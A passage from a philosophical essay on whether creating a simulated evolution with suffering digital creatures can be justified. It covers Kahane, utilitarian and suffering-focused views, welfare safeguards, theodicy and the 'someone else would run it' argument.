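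The same reasoning appears in discussions of space settlement. In a reply to JordanStone on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter imagines a galaxy with 10,000 hellish star systems, 10 million heavenly ones and 10 billion that are ordinary but good. The commenter thinks this future would still be wonderful in total, but that a real galactic civilisation without strong governance has a high chance of turning out bad overall.

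That second point matters for the example, in which any civilisation that arises is good. Suppose instead that a civilisation is certain to arise but could be either good, at +3,000, or equally bad, at −3,000. The simulation then has positive expected value only if the probability of a good civilisation is above two thirds.

The argument from scale can also justify running the simulation when later happiness is very unlikely. If the civilisation were a million times larger, and happiness and suffering were weighted equally, a chance of about one in three million would be enough. A creator who acted on that chance would almost certainly produce the suffering without the happiness. Some total utilitarians accept this, while others take it as a reason not to rely on expected value when the chances are tiny.

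### Was evolution worth it on Earth?

Earth is the only known case in which a long animal stage led to a civilisation. In *Was Evolution Worth It?*, Guy Kahane asks whether the result justifies the suffering, and he distinguishes two versions of this question. One, from Derek Parfit, is whether the good in a history outweighs the bad. The other, from Bernard Williams's writing on Nietzsche, is whether the horrors were necessary for the achievements. Kahane thinks a history was worth it only if it passes both tests, so even if the good outweighs the bad, the horrors were not worth it if something equally good could realistically have come about without them.

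He first considers the overall balance of happiness and suffering. He mostly assumes that the value of a history is the sum of the value in it, that an animal's welfare depends on its pleasure and pain, and that nothing has value until something can feel. He also relies on a disputed argument that most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy over their lives. If that is right, he concludes, the world's total value was already hugely negative when the first humans appeared. Quadrillions of sentient animals had lived by then, so even a slight excess of suffering in the average year would have added up to a vast amount.

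For the overall balance to be positive, humanity would have to add more good than the animals' history added bad. Parfit thought that the human history he knew about contained more happiness than suffering, and Kahane grants this for the sake of argument. But if only pleasure and pain count, humans have so far made up little of the deficit, because they are so few compared with all the animals before them.

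Someone might reply that friendship, knowledge and art are worth more than pleasure. Kahane finds it implausible that any amount of such a good outweighs any amount of pleasure or pain, since the first person to leave a handprint on a cave wall would then have made up for hundreds of millions of years of suffering. He also points out that watching *La Dolce Vita* could not make a life of unrelieved agony worth living. He takes more seriously the idea that these goods are worth much more than pleasure but can still be outweighed, though even then he doubts that humanity has achieved enough so far.

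The deficit is even harder to make up if happiness in one life does not simply balance suffering in another. Parfit suggested that at least a hundred very good lives could outweigh one life that was worse than nothing but not terrible. If the same ratio applied to animals, outweighing a quadrillion bad animal lives would take a hundred quadrillion very good ones, about a million times the number of humans who have ever lived. Kahane notes that the ratio might apply only to the suffering of persons.

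Kahane thinks the deficit probably remains but does not claim to know whether it always will. Humanity may die out soon or last for millions of years, and it may treat other animals better or worse than it does now.

### Could the good have come another way?

Kahane's second test is whether there was a realistic alternative. You can regret just missing a train, but it makes little sense to regret that you can't teleport. Likewise, evolution's suffering calls for regret overall only if something better could realistically have happened.

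He argues that the animals themselves could not have had much better lives. When gazelles escape, lions starve, and when food becomes plentiful, animals multiply until it is scarce again. Any large improvement would also have caused different animals to be born, so it would not have benefited the ones that actually lived (the non-identity problem). If most wild lives are bad, it would have been best for those animals never to have lived.

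If it doesn't matter which individuals exist, history could have gone better in more ways. For example, evolution could have produced a kinder or cleverer species than ours. But Kahane points out that the path to such a species might have contained even more animal suffering. He sees no realistic history in which minds evolved without suffering on a massive scale. The remaining alternative is a universe in which nothing ever feels anything, which he calls the zero option.

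He provisionally rejects the zero option, because it would leave a universe with nothing of value and the rational beings who come later might still turn things around. If there is a decent chance that the good will eventually outweigh the bad, he thinks we can regard evolution's suffering as a necessary evil. In a footnote, he asks whether the same reasoning would make us accept a thousand-year Reich that murdered billions on the way to a glorious future, and he admits that he struggles with the question. He thinks it helps that most of the animals' lives were short, which limits how much each animal suffered.

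Kahane writes in another footnote that even if evolution was worth it, this in no way entails that anyone could permissibly have brought such a history about on purpose. Nature had a narrow range of possibilities, so its suffering could be necessary in a way that suffering in a God's creation could not be, since a God could have done anything. The creator of a simulation is somewhere in between, and can intervene, try another method or decline to start.

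The zero option is also much less bleak for a creator. Kahane accepted the animals' suffering because the alternative on Earth was that nothing of value would ever have existed. No creator faces that alternative, because a creator who stops at microbes leaves a universe that still contains the creator, other people and whatever they go on to do.

A total utilitarian could answer that a vast simulated civilisation might still be worth more than everything that already exists. Also, for someone who judges acts only by their outcomes, it is always permissible to cause the best available outcome. So total utilitarians can't use the footnote to avoid their own conclusion, but they have to compare the simulation with everything else the creator could do.

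### One creature's joy and another's agony

The sums above treat happiness and suffering as if a single being felt them all. It makes sense for someone to accept an hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, because the same person bears the discomfort and gets the relief. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this way of choosing to a whole society and so fail to take the distinction between persons seriously. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there are only separate people, with no larger being who suffers a sacrifice and then enjoys the benefit. Sacrificing one person for others therefore benefits only the others.

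Likewise, an evolution simulation has no welfare of its own, only the welfare of its separate creatures. Some philosophers think the separateness of individuals matters only for persons, in which case adding up the creatures' welfare would be acceptable. Nozick considered combining utilitarianism for animals with stricter rules for people, but doubted that utilitarianism was a complete moral account even for animals.

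In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would agree to design human destiny so that everyone is finally happy and at peace, if he had to torture one small child to death to do it. Alyosha says no. The question is relevant to the creator of a simulation because it is about what a builder may do, rather than how to judge a world that already exists.

Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) describes a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child locked in a filthy basement. Everyone knows about the child. Most learn to live with it, but a few leave and don't come back. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* cites the story in rejecting the test of whether there is more pleasure than suffering.

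Both stories have one victim and many beneficiaries, whereas an evolution simulation could have thousands of victims for every beneficiary. But a hatchling that starves within days suffers far less than a child kept in a basement for years. The creator may not even want the hatchling to suffer. Selection requires some creatures to leave fewer offspring than others, but it doesn't require them to suffer. Daniel's simulation in Egan's story is closer to Omelas, because he used hunger to make the Phites innovate and needed them to feel it.

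### How utilitarians reply

One utilitarian reply is that everyone accepts harming some people to benefit others. For example, governments approve vaccines that seriously harm a few people because they protect many more. But the people harmed by a vaccine usually had good reason to take it beforehand, since it was likely to help them too, while the hatchling never had a similar prospect of benefit.

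The economist John Harsanyi imagined choosing a society without knowing who you will be in it, with an equal chance of being anyone. He argued that a rational person would choose the society with the highest average welfare. In the earlier example of 990 short bad lives and 10 long good ones, average welfare is +1.01, so by his reasoning you should prefer a random one of those lives to a life with zero welfare. Rawls thought people choosing without knowing their place would focus on the worst-off positions instead. Another difficulty is that no creature ever chooses from this position, since a hatchling is already one of the 990 by the time it exists.

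The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, defends utilitarians against the charge that they treat individuals' interests as interchangeable means to a larger total. He thinks some versions of utilitarianism deserve the charge, but that on a better version we should care about each individual's welfare for its own sake. On that version, a creator who ran the simulation should regard every starving hatchling as a separate loss that the civilisation's happiness does not erase, even if it justifies the loss.

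Seth Lazar objects that this changes only the utilitarian's attitude. He thinks the separateness of persons is about what we ought to do, and that we ought not to assume a benefit to one person can cancel an equal loss to another. Chappell (2018) agrees that benefits and losses do not cancel, and says this is central to his own account. But his utilitarian can still make the same choices as one who cares only about the total, so a creator who feels each loss properly can still run the simulation and treat the hatchlings no differently.

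Chappell also replies, in *Separate people have independent value*, that only people who add up harms fully respect the separateness of persons, because they treat five people being tortured to death as five times as bad as one. This is a good reason to count every victim, but it isn't yet a reason to think that other creatures' happiness can justify what happens to those victims. Counting every victim also makes the animal stage look much worse.

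The utilitarian replies seem to show that one can add up welfare without forgetting whose welfare it is, but they don't show that a creator is permitted to impose the losses. Someone who thinks it wrong to sacrifice one being for another will still object to the simulation, however large a civilisation it produces.

### Giving suffering more weight

People can also accept that happiness is good but reject the outweighing argument because they think suffering matters more. Jamie Mayerfeld argues in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999) that relieving suffering is a more important duty than promoting happiness. Magnus Vinding, in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), gives priority to preventing suffering, especially extreme suffering.

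Philosophers often discuss such views in the form of negative utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering, and happiness counts for little or nothing. *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, by Toby Ord, distinguishes four versions, which lead to different answers in the example with invented numbers.

| Version | How it weighs happiness | The simulation in the example |
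|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only suffering counts | Bad, and worse if the civilisation arises |
| Lexical | Happiness counts, but no amount outweighs any suffering | Bad at any probability |
| Lexical threshold | No amount of happiness outweighs suffering past a certain point | Bad if the suffering passes that point |
| Weak | Suffering counts more, at some rate of exchange | At double weight, breaks even at p = 1 |

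Ord argues against all four versions of negative utilitarianism. He tests the absolute version by imagining a utopia without suffering that is about to lose nearly all its joy, leaving its people only muzak and potatoes to enjoy. An absolute negative utilitarian would not care whether this happened. He tests the lexical version by adding one thorn prick to the utopia. A lexical negative utilitarian would give up nearly all the joy to prevent the prick, even though the person pricked thought smelling the rose was worth it.

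Ord argues against a threshold by considering a long series of pains, from agony down to a pinprick, each barely different from the next. If each is only finitely many times worse than the one below it, then agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. By the same reasoning, the agony of a million people is only finitely many times worse than the agony of one. Since some amount of happiness can outweigh a pinprick, a large enough amount should outweigh the agony of a million people. A defender of the threshold has to say that a barely noticeable increase in pain, or one extra pinprick, can make things infinitely worse, or that extra happiness can add only a limited amount of value. Ord finds all of these options unattractive, but he can imagine someone accepting one.

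The argument against the weak version is about units. To say that a unit of suffering counts twice as much as a unit of happiness, you need a way to tell that the two units are the same size. Ord thinks you can't define them by their moral importance, because they would then be equally important by definition. You could define them by how much they affect a person's welfare. But suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, as people do when they train for a race. Someone who gives suffering triple weight would have to call this a bad trade, at −5 overall, although it makes everyone better off.

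Benthamite suggests another way to define the units. One unit of happiness is the experience of the happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of particles, and one unit of suffering is the experience of the most miserable brain that could be built from the same number. These definitions make it meaningful to say that suffering counts double, but they don't give a reason to believe it.

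Knutsson (2016) criticises Ord's essay for making strong claims without enough caveats and without mentioning published work that challenges them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* argues that he misrepresents both negative utilitarianism and the philosopher Karl Popper, whose remarks inspired the view. One of the best-known objections to negative utilitarianism, which R. N. Smart published in 1958, is that a negative utilitarian should destroy the world to end all suffering. But a classical utilitarian would also have to kill everyone if happier beings could take their place. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who argues against negative utilitarianism, acknowledges that many of the common objections have counterparts like this.

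Ord's most persuasive cases involve people who accept some pain for the sake of their own happiness. An evolution simulation is different, because the creatures that suffer in the animal stage are not the ones that are happy later. You can agree with him about the gym and the rose and still deny that one creature's happiness makes up for another's agony. But the claim that no amount of happiness in other lives could make up for it is still open to his argument about gradual steps, because lives, like pains, can differ by barely noticeable amounts.

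Ord also discusses utopias built on the forced suffering of innocent people. He agrees that there is something abhorrent about them, but he does not think giving suffering extra weight explains why, since such a utopia would still seem wrong if it contained less suffering than the alternative. He thinks the intuition is about how the happiness came about. If he is right, readers disturbed by Omelas have a reason to doubt that only consequences matter, which counts against both negative and classical utilitarianism.

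### Would the descendants' gratitude justify it?

Daniel appeals to Julie's gratitude, and Richard Dawkins has similarly remarked of real life that we have cause to give thanks for the evolutionary processes that produced us. If a simulated civilisation felt grateful for the processes that produced it, its creator might take this as a sign that the simulation had been justified.

Kahane's *Optimism without Theism?* explains why being glad that you exist doesn't show that the world is good overall. You can think that things went very badly and still be glad that, given this, you are here. The paper also separates whether the world is good from whether we owe our existence to past suffering. The world could be wonderful even if our existence depended on terrible suffering, and it could be terrible even if our existence didn't depend on the suffering in it.

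The descendants' gratitude would be some evidence that their own lives were going well. But the example already includes their happiness in its 3,500 units, so adding their gratitude would count the same good twice. The survivors are also an unrepresentative group to ask, because almost all of the creatures with reason to complain died long before any creature could talk.

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, discusses a similar mistake in ordinary decisions. A fourteen-year-old who is considering having a child knows that if she has one, she will love him and be glad he exists. She would be mistaken to conclude from this that she should conceive now, because she can also expect to be glad she waited if she does, so the same reasoning would support both choices. Her later gladness can be reasonable without showing that she chose well, because it comes from loving a particular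 child who exists only because of that choice.

A creator has the same problem. A different simulation might have produced a different civilisation, whose members would have been just as pleased to exist as this one's. Even a creator who stopped the simulation at microbes might reasonably be glad of that decision years later.

Gratitude also counts only if it is reasonable. Harman gives the example of a drug that would ruin her judgment and leave her happy that she took it, which is no reason to take it. Daniel planned to select for creatures who were happy and grateful. If he had succeeded, their gratitude would have been evidence only that the selection had worked, and even if it was sincere, they could not have thanked him on behalf of the Phites who starved. Ivan Karamazov makes a similar point about forgiveness when he says that a mother may forgive her son's killer for her own suffering,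 but not for her son's.

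## The case for running it with the suffering kept down

A creator can want to run evolution past the microbes without believing that anyone's later happiness makes up for a hatchling's hunger. Similarly, few researchers who test drugs on mice think the mice benefit overall. They say that the work matters, that they can't do it without animals, and that they hurt the animals as little as possible. Under the conditional view, the creator of a simulation can make the same defence, provided that the creator also looks after the creatures.

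### Rules for laboratory animals

William Russell and Rex Burch proposed the "three Rs" of animal research in 1959. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, suggests that similar principles might guide research on some digital creatures. Replacement means preferring methods that use no animals. Reduction means getting comparable information from fewer animals. Refinement means minimizing pain and distress and improving the animals' lives, for instance with painkillers and suitable housing. Bostrom warns against applying the rules unchanged, because digital minds may differ from animals in ways that bring both new problems and new opportunities.

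To apply replacement, the creator has to check whether a simulation with nothing sentient in it would serve their purpose. Tierra, for example, is enough for studying how parasites spread, but not for learning how sentience evolves. However, people choose their purposes, and they can easily describe one so narrowly that only their favourite method can achieve it.

Reducing the number of creatures to limit suffering also makes selection less effective. In a small population, luck affects who leaves descendants more than small inherited advantages do. By a standard rule of thumb in population genetics, selection acts effectively on an advantage only if it is larger than about 1/(2N), where N is the number of breeding creatures. That threshold is 0.1 percent with 500 breeding creatures and 0.0001 percent with 500,000. A creator who keeps the population small may therefore need many more generations,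 or may never get the intended creatures.

An experiment can follow all three Rs and still not be worth doing. Bostrom notes that in the United Kingdom every project experimenting on living vertebrates or cephalopods needs a licence, and that every application must include an assessment of harms and benefits. British laboratories carry out fewer than three million procedures on animals a year. Kahane estimated that quadrillions of sentient animals lived before the first humans, so a purpose that justifies an ordinary drug trial doesn't come close to justifying a simulation on the scale of Earth.

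The conditional view also seems to need an upper limit on how badly any one creature may suffer. Otherwise an important enough purpose could justify any amount of suffering, and the view would differ little from the outweighing argument. European Union law has such a limit for animals. With narrow exceptions, it forbids procedures that cause severe pain or distress if it is likely to last and nobody can relieve it.

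Anyone who rejects animal experiments will reject the conditional view for the same reasons. Even people who accept animal experiments usually wouldn't accept the same experiments on humans. No ethics committee would approve a painful experiment on unwilling people just because the researchers used few subjects and housed them well. So the comparison with laboratory animals could justify at most the animal stage of a simulation. Once its creatures are as intelligent as the later Phites, the creator would need something closer to their agreement.

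### Sandberg's virtual mice

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg discusses whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and building software that works in essentially the same way. He proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals, under which researchers should treat an emulated animal as they would the real one unless they have evidence that the two differ in a relevant way. Without such evidence, they should assume that pinching an emulated mouse's tail is as cruel as pinching a real mouse's tail.

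In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, so he prefers to be cautious. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* reports what he would accept as evidence against suffering. If the emulation's electrical activity looked nothing like the animal's, the copy would be a poor one. If it looked like an epileptic seizure, there would probably be no consciousness, though he finds that case closer to worrying.

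He doesn't want to ban the research. He says virtual painkillers could work far better than real ones, because a programmer could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. Supporters of emulation also have a goal that many people would find important, which is to replace laboratory animals with emulated brains. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* describes the argument that achieving this would justify harming some animals to develop the emulations. That argument doesn't hold if the project fails, or if the emulated mouse has the same moral weight as the mouse it replaces.

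Both of Sandberg's proposals are harder to apply to evolved creatures. A programmer can compare an emulated mouse with a real one, but a Phite has no real counterpart. The mouse's programmer also knows roughly where to look for pain signals, because neuroscientists have studied them in mice for decades. Nobody designed or labelled the signals in an evolved creature, so its creator would have to find them by analysing how the creature works, and might have to find them again after evolution had rearranged them.

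Pain is also only part of the problem, as Ars Technica points out. Sandberg worries, among other things, that emulated people could be kept in monotonous surroundings or left switched off indefinitely. A simulated mouse that felt no pain could still be frightened, hungry or bored.

### Does selection need failure to hurt?

Suppose a variant makes up a share p of a population and leaves w₁ offspring on average, while everyone else leaves w₂. Its share in the next generation is

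p′ = pw₁ / (pw₁ + (1 − p)w₂)

The formula contains only numbers of offspring. If a variant starts at 1 percent of the population and leaves 10 percent more offspring than its rivals, it passes half the population after 49 generations. This happens whether the rivals starve in agony or live long, comfortable lives with slightly fewer children. Tierra's parasites spread this way, though probably nothing in Tierra felt anything.

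Selection therefore requires reproductive failure but not pain. Pain does help creatures avoid injury, however. People born unable to feel it burn themselves or bite their tongues without noticing, and many die young. A creator who removes pain may have to give the creatures another form of protection.

### Blunting pain

If the creator weakens the pain signal, the creatures will injure themselves more often. Any mutation that restores the signal will then tend to spread, and after enough generations the pain will return. To prevent this, the creator has to keep whatever weakens the signal outside the inherited code, where mutations can't change it.

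A better painkiller would remove the unpleasantness of pain without changing behaviour, so selection would continue exactly as before. It isn't clear that anyone could make one. Some patients on morphine report that they still have the pain but no longer mind it, so humans can have the sensation without the unpleasantness. But these patients also try less hard to escape the pain. Functionalists define mental states by what they do, so they will say that a state is agony if it seizes a creature's attention and drives it to escape as forcefully as agony does. On that view, the creator can't reduce the suffering without also changing the behaviour.

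Some pain, however, has almost no effect on behaviour that matters for reproduction. A gazelle that a lion is already eating will leave no more offspring, no matter how much pain it feels. Removing its pain at that point would hardly affect selection. The same is true of the pain from many diseases of old age.

Reducing disease would be another easy improvement. Dainton, in *Natural evil*, notes that human beings have one copy of a gene that suppresses tumours, while elephants have twenty and rarely get cancer. The creator of a simulation could give its creatures extra copies. This would change which creatures survived, but it wouldn't stop evolution.

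### Swift death and early removal

The creator could also let creatures die but make their deaths quicker. Tierra's reaper deletes a program in one step, and a creator could delete a starving animal just as fast. This affects selection only if some of the animals would have recovered. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 starving hatchlings would eventually find food. Deleting all of them at the first sign of hunger spares 980 a slow death, but it also removes 20 possible parents and any inherited traits that would have helped them survive. If the creator waits until only one in 1,000 would recover, selection works almost as it would without the deletions, but the hatchlings go hungry for longer.

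Daniel relied on hunger as an incentive, so swift death was no use to him. Other creators might only want bad foragers to leave fewer descendants, and a quick death achieves that as well as a slow one.

The creator may not need to kill them. A creature moved to a comfortable sanctuary leaves no descendants in the main simulation, so it affects selection there in the same way as a creature that dies. The creator would need computing power to run the sanctuary and a way to know which creatures to move. According to Dainton, a maker who isn't all-knowing may have to build a complicated world and watch it to learn how it will unfold. If so, nobody can identify in advance every creature that will suffer, but a creator can act on warning signs, such as a creature's energy falling below a set level.

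The creator could prevent most early deaths by controlling births. In a world with food for 100 creatures that reproduce without mating, the 50 best foragers out of 100 could have two offspring each and the other 50 none. Every creature would eat well and live a full life, the next generation would again number 100, and selection for foraging would be strong. Daniel stopped evolution when he ended both births and deaths, but he could have kept it going by ending only the deaths from hunger. Controlling births would still hurt creatures that badly wanted children, as the Phites did.

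### Pearce's gradients of well-being

The philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering in all living things, including humans. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he answers the worry that creatures without suffering would have no reason to do anything. He thinks differences in well-being could still motivate them, with their feelings ranging from good to wonderful rather than from misery to pleasure.

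Suppose a creature's well-being is −6 when it is starving and +2 after a meal. If the creator raises every state by 7 points, starving becomes +1 and eating becomes +9. Eating is still 8 points better than starving. If the creature chooses by comparing its options, it will make the same choices as before, and selection will act on the same behaviour. Pearce points to people who are cheerful nearly all the time and still pursue their goals energetically.

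The new scale may not describe anything real, because a creature used to +9 might feel terrible at +1. The creator would then have only relabelled its misery. The cheerful people are evidence against this, since their bad days seem milder than other people's. But few of them are starving, and we don't know whether a mildly pleasant state could make an animal search for food as desperately as hunger does.

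Mutation could also bring the suffering back, because a creature that feels hunger at −6 may search for food slightly harder than one that feels it at +1, and its descendants would then take over. As with painkillers, the creator would have to fix the floor in a part of the simulation that evolution can't alter. That requires knowing how the creatures' feelings depend on their code, and a creator who chose evolution because nobody knows how to build feelings probably wouldn't know this.

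These measures also make the simulation less like Earth. A biologist studying how hunger and predators shaped animal minds could object that a world without them would give the wrong answer. Someone who only wanted to produce minds could not make that objection. A creator who says that suffering is unavoidable may mean that evolution would stop without it, that the results would be less realistic, or that the simulation would take longer and cost more. Extra time and expense are weak excuses for letting creatures starve. Realism is a better one if the research question is important, but the creator then has to show that it is.

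### Building the minds directly

The most thorough form of replacement is to skip evolution and design the creatures. HedWeb's *Objections*, a page on Pearce's site, argues against simulations that would repeat our own history, because the same computing power could instead run as many paradises as possible. Most people think life is worth living despite its tragedies, and they might think a simulation like our world is worth running for the same reason. Pearce replies that this judgment is partly an inherited bias towards the way things are, and that nobody would choose to recreate their last toothache.

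Designing conscious beings instead of evolving them would also cause suffering. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, Metzinger compares the first conscious machines to severely impaired infants. They would have all kinds of defects and would feel them, and no one would represent them on an ethics committee. But a designer might make a few hundred faulty prototypes, examine each and stop. That would be bad, but on a much smaller scale than evolving millions of generations of animals.

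A creator can reply that nobody knows how to design a mind that feels, whereas evolution has produced such minds at least once. This may be true, and it is the best argument that no gentler method exists. But the same ignorance makes the creator's promise to look after the creatures less credible, because someone who doesn't understand sentience well enough to build it will struggle to recognise it in an unfamiliar creature, let alone relieve its suffering.

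### "There was no other way"

Theologians have long had to explain why a good God would make a world with so much suffering. Some of these explanations, called theodicies, resemble the conditional view. The theologian Christopher Southgate, who trained as a biochemist, argues in *The Groaning of Creation* (2008) that evolution was probably the only way God could give rise to the beauty, diversity and sentience of life on Earth. He doesn't think this is a sufficient answer for the individual animals that lose out. White pelicans, for example, usually hatch a second chick as a spare, which generally starves if the first is healthy. Southgate adds that God suffers alongside such creatures and that they can flourish in an afterlife.

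Critics ask why a God who can make a heaven without predators didn't begin with one. Southgate tentatively answers that heaven can preserve selves that evolution has produced but could not have produced them itself. This is hard to accept if God is all-powerful, because such a God has no shortage of time, knowledge or computing power and is limited only by logic. Creating a pelican without evolution involves no obvious contradiction.

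The creator of a simulation has limits, and Dainton uses this to offer people who believe in God an explanation of evil. Perhaps our world is a simulation made by technologically advanced beings who are neither all-powerful, all-knowing nor perfectly good, and they are to blame for its diseases and disasters. He compares asking why the world contains so much suffering to asking why the *Grand Theft Auto* games contain so much violence, since in both cases the designers chose it.

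This defence of God counts against the creator of a simulation. Philosophers call a famine that nobody caused a natural evil, as opposed to a moral evil such as murder. But the creator of a simulation set the food supply and decided how nature would work, so they can't blame nature for a hatchling's death.

Limited options can still excuse a painful method. Before anaesthetics, a surgeon who cut out a tumour did nothing wrong by causing pain, since there was no other way to save the patient. But the lack of anaesthetics would not have excused a surgeon who cut open a healthy leg out of curiosity. The lack of a gentler method justifies the pain only if the operation is worth doing despite it. Likewise, a creator who says the suffering was necessary shows only that a particular goal required it, not that the goal was worth it. Kahane's condition that there be no realistic alternative is hard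 for a creator to meet, because the creator can always decline to run the simulation or, as Primo pointed out, wait.

Dainton considers the objection that a good God would never have allowed world-making technology because people could misuse it so badly. He replies that ordinary technology already permits horrors on an enormous scale, and that most simulated people may lead lives well worth living. Schwitzgebel (2024) reports in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* that Chalmers has a similarly favourable view of life in a large, stable simulation, which could contain real emotions, relationships and accomplishments. This supports a creator who can provide such lives, but not one whose simulation consists mostly of creatures that die within days.

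### Must moral beings be able to suffer?

The game designer Richard Bartle, in an article republished by the University of Essex, argues that if a virtual world's characters are as intelligent as we are and have free will, their creator can't remove suffering completely. He says such characters must be moral beings, who must have developed their morals by reflecting on right and wrong, and that they couldn't have done so unless bad things could happen to them.

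His argument can justify only limited suffering. It requires that bad things be possible, but broken promises, unfair shares and hurt feelings would give people a good deal to reflect on without famine or bone cancer. It also doesn't apply to creatures that never think about right and wrong, which may be nearly all the creatures that suffer in an evolution simulation. Those creatures don't need to suffer for the people who evolve much later to be free.

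Bartle says the usual standard in modern societies is that you may make free-thinking individuals suffer only if they agree or if it saves someone from something worse. Characters who don't exist yet can't agree to a world of suffering. He leaves open whether anyone should create free characters at all, and calls this the biggest question.

### A heaven for the creatures

A creator who can't prevent the suffering could perhaps make up for it. Sandberg mentioned to Merali the idea of moving mistreated inhabitants into a pleasant simulation when the first one ends, which he admits comes from religion. A good afterlife would benefit the creature that suffered, rather than someone else later, so if done properly it would answer the complaint that most of the victims gain nothing.

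But the creator would have to choose which version of the creature to move. Merali gives the example of a woman whose memory Alzheimer's disease has destroyed. It seems unfair to send her to paradise in that condition, so perhaps a younger version should go. The creator then has to decide whether to take her from before or after she fell in love, had a child, changed her religion or went through something terrible. Sandberg suggests that the creator might have to resurrect copies from every point in her life.

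Suppose a woman lives for eighty years and develops Alzheimer's near the end. Copying her from every year of her life would create eighty people with a claim to be her. A copy from age thirty has never had Alzheimer's, so its happiness doesn't compensate anyone for the disease. The version at the end of her life most deserves compensation but is least able to enjoy it. Curing her and keeping whatever memories remain seems better than replacing her with her younger self, though it won't bring back what she has lost.

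If a hatchling starved on its third day, the creator could restore its last saved state and feed it. It is unclear whether the adult bird would be the same individual in any sense that matters, but the creator would at least have done something for the hatchling's sake. Doing this for every hatchling would take a huge amount of computing power, because there are so many. A creator with enough to give them all long and happy lives afterwards could probably have run a much gentler simulation to begin with.

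Shiffrin's balloon case is also relevant, since paying Unlucky damages wouldn't have given Wealthy permission to drop the gold. A reliable afterlife would make running the simulation much less bad, and people who think the good in a life can make up for the bad in the same life might consider it permissible. But they would have to trust the creator to provide the afterlife, and Daniel's promise to revive Primo's parents shows how little such a promise can be worth.

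### Who can be trusted with such power?

Simulated creatures can't enforce anything against their creator. Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) examines this problem through brain emulations, whose minds can be changed or erased by anyone with access to the computer. Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life, on the condition that Balthasar will control a hidden device that can alter the child's personality or kill the child instantly. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept if he and everyone around him always act justly, but wrong in a world where people enjoy cruelty.

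Real people fall somewhere in between, so Chomanski concludes that the answer depends on what constrains them. He prefers several competing institutions to one central authority. For evolution simulations, the simplest safeguard would be an outside body with the power to demand changes or stop the run, as a licensing authority can with animal experiments. A creator who tells nobody about the project lacks even that safeguard. The genie's offer is also far better than what most creatures in an evolution simulation would get, since the embryo's prospects are good apart from the device. Even good oversight that prevents abuse can't make a hatchling's ordinary life decent.

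### What our own world would suggest about its makers

Schwitzgebel asks what we should think of our creators if we are living in a simulation, which he considers 0.1 to 1 percent likely. The world contains plenty of suffering that looks unnecessary, from tooth decay to the Holocaust, so any creators we have either can't prevent it or prefer not to.

If our world is a simulation and its creators can't intervene in it, Schwitzgebel finds them pathetic. He thinks a world with billions of suffering people "needs a good user interface", and that creators who couldn't even give Hitler a heart attack made a terrible design mistake. He thinks it more likely that anyone able to create such a world could also adjust it. In that case our creators chose to leave the suffering in place, which would make them cruel or at best grossly irresponsible. That would make our world worse than one where suffering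 comes from indifferent forces, just as it is worse for a child to die of neglect than in an accident no one could foresee. Schwitzgebel says creators owe their creatures benevolence because they are responsible for the creatures' existence and for how happy or miserable they are.

The creators might adapt Leibniz's claim that this is the best of all possible worlds, and reply that it is the best technologically feasible one and that any repair would have made it worse. Or they might say that the experiment required them not to interfere. Schwitzgebel allows that someone who already knows the creator is good might reasonably believe something like this. But someone who starts from the evidence of starving children and badly designed backs has little reason to.

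The argument relies on our inability to think of a good reason for the suffering, and the creators might know one that we don't. The creator of a new simulation can't use that defense, because a reviewer can ask for the reason before the run starts. The reviewer can also ask why there is no control for stopping a famine. If the answer is that it would be expensive, the suffering is avoidable.

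## The argument that someone else would run it anyway

A creator who has no good answer to such a reviewer can still argue that refusing would achieve nothing, because someone else would run the simulation anyway. Daniel says this to Julie as she leaves. In this replacement argument, "someone else will do it" can mean at least three things, and each depends on different facts.

If someone else would run the simulation anyway, refusing may not reduce the total suffering. This requires another run that is practically certain, at least as bad, and would go ahead only if the first creator refuses. If the other creator would run a simulation either way, refusing prevents all the suffering in the first creator's simulation.

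The argument can mean that the creator's run would displace a worse one. This is a stronger claim, because it implies that the run is good and not just harmless. It holds only if a rival would cause more suffering and the creator's run would stop the rival's.

The argument can also mean that the creator must succeed first to set the rules. Daniel resorts to this version when Julie questions him, calling the situation "a race to decide between Godhood and enslavement". It can justify a run only if whoever succeeds first gains control over what everyone else does, uses that control well, and has no gentler way of getting it.

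Egan gives Daniel little evidence for any of these claims. Daniel has bought out the inventor of the process for making the crystals, and each crystal costs about half a billion dollars. None of the competitors he watches is evolving anything; they are working on a search engine, avatars of dead clients and robots that play with coloured blocks.

### How likely must displacement be?

Suppose that a rival would run a simulation with probability 0.8, causing 100 units of suffering, and that the creator's gentler version would cause 60. Let d be the chance that the creator's run prevents the rival's, in the cases where the rival would otherwise have gone ahead. If the creator refuses, the expected suffering is 0.8 × 100 = 80. If the creator runs the simulation, it is

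60 + 80(1 − d) = 140 − 80d

Running the simulation therefore lowers expected suffering only if 80d is greater than 60, so d must be above 0.75. At d = 0.9 the total is 68, modestly lower than the 80 expected without running it. At d = 0.5 the total is 100, and at d = 0 it is 140.

The threshold for d is the suffering in the creator's own run divided by the suffering expected from the rival. It falls to 0.25 if the creator's run causes only 20 units, and to 0.075 if the rival's run would cause 1,000. But if the rival's run would cause the original 100 units and has only an even chance of going ahead, no value of d is high enough, because the creator would cause 60 units to prevent an expected 50.

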